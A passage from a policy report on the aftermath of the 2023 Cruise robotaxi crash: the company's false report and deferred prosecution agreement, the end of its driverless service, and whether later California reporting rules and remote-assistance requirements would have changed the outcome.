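The last of these reports came closest to addressing whether Cruise was relying on its remote assistants. Cruise had to disclose the measures and thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or cut back its operations. If it was counting on the assistants to reduce risk, the report should have included a measure of their performance, but NHTSA did not specifically ask for one. NHTSA also wanted mileage broken down by type of operation, but its examples were cars with a safety operator, cars without one, and cars driving with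 the automated system switched off, with no separate category for driving with remote help.

An agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California let Cruise avoid prosecution over the false report and included a $500,000 fine. The agreement runs for three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that Cruise also had to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports. Officials gave the company credit for its prompt internal investigation.

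The charge was about what Cruise wrote, so the case did not test whether the car's design was safe or whether the Arizona staff could have helped. The same was true of the other two fines. The three fines totaled $2,112,500, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the pedestrian in a settlement, according to SFist.

### The end of the robotaxi service

No regulator ordered Cruise to close. The DMV's suspension applied only in California and allowed for reinstatement. Cruise itself paused its driverless fleet in every city on October 26, 2023, citing its new risk estimate, the DMV's decision and the need to rebuild trust. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and in December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. When NHTSA closed its investigation the following month, it noted that Cruise had ceased business operations and that none of its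 driving systems were in use on public roads.

After the closure, several of the remedies had little to apply to. Cruise had promised to install the recall software on its driverless fleet before returning it to service. It had already updated its cars with safety drivers, but the driverless cars did not return, so the update was never tried in the conditions of October 2. Cruise's first report to NHTSA on how it assessed safety was due in late December 2024, after GM had announced its decision. The public therefore has no track record for judging whether either remedy would have worked.

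### Whether later rules would have changed October 2

The CPUC adopted new reporting rules on November 7, 2024, in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). CPUC staff had proposed the rules in May 2023, more than four months before the crash, because driverless cars were blocking traffic, transit and emergency crews.

The rules define a new term, "stoppage event", as when a car stops, cannot continue without outside help, and stays there for a set time. Remote assistance counts as outside help. Companies must report details of each stoppage event that lasts at least two minutes during passenger service, and fleetwide figures for those that last at least 30 seconds.

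Cruise would not have had to report the car's first stop on October 2 to the CPUC, because it lasted about a twentieth of a second and the car then moved off by itself. For the final stop, Cruise would have had to report where the car stopped, for how long, and how it left the scene. But the CPUC asks for response times only when staff attend in person. Cruise would not have had to report when an assistant in Arizona connected, what the assistant saw, or whether anyone tried to stop the car.

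San Francisco had suggested that reporting every request for remote assistance could be useful. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the cars that staff had to retrieve. The CPUC chose a middle position. Reports under its rules include long stops that remote staff resolve but omit brief sessions, including those in which an assistant makes a quick decision about safety.

A car that stays stopped because someone may be underneath it also counts as a stoppage event if the stop is long enough. But companies must identify any federal crash report connected with a stop, so regulators can distinguish stops after a collision from ordinary breakdowns.

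The decision also closed the gap in state crash reporting. Companies must now send the CPUC unredacted copies of their NHTSA crash reports when they file them, if the car was in passenger service, which includes an empty car waiting for a customer. Under this rule the CPUC would probably have received a written account on October 3, but it would have been the same account NHTSA received, which left out the dragging.

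The DMV has also revised its rules. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires the department's approval for deployment and provides a separate application for companies that want to change an existing permit. Cruise already had the DMV's approval in October 2023, so another review would have helped only if officials had asked what a car does when it loses track of someone it has just hit.

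The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) discusses automated trucks that must leave their normal routes because of an incident or road closure. It notes that a truck may need to transition to a minimal risk condition if the detour takes it outside the area it can handle. That is sensible if the road around the truck is clear. On October 2, though, the danger came from the car's attempt to reach that condition, so a rule needs to cover the movement as well as the final stop.

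Lawmakers have paid more attention to the remote workers, but Senator Markey's 2026 inquiry imposed no requirements. The table compares what different kinds of requirement would have done on October 2, whether they came from Congress, NHTSA or a state.

| Requirement | While the car was moving | After it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Better training for remote staff | Little or no effect, because the assistants connected too late | Could have led to an earlier 911 call and a clearer warning to Cruise's incident team |
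| Remote staff based in the United States | No effect, because they were already in Arizona | No effect |
| A limit on response time | No effect at 10 seconds or more, because the car made its final stop after 8.8 seconds | Little effect, because an assistant was already connected |
| A report on each remote session after a crash | No effect | Could have shown regulators when the assistant connected and what was on the screen |
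| No movement after a possible collision with a person until someone approves it | Would have prevented the dragging if the assistant gave the right answer | Would have kept the car in place for the rescue |

Most of these requirements are still worthwhile for other reasons. Training matters whenever an assistant tells a car to proceed, and a limit on response times could shorten the time that a stuck car blocks an ambulance. But the requirements regulate remote assistants, and the failure on October 2 was that the car acted without waiting for one to respond.

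More disclosure might not have led a regulator to require cars to wait for a remote assistant before moving after a collision. Cruise had already disclosed in its December 2022 passenger safety plan that a car might relocate after a collision, and the CPUC approved the citywide service eight months later without that requirement.
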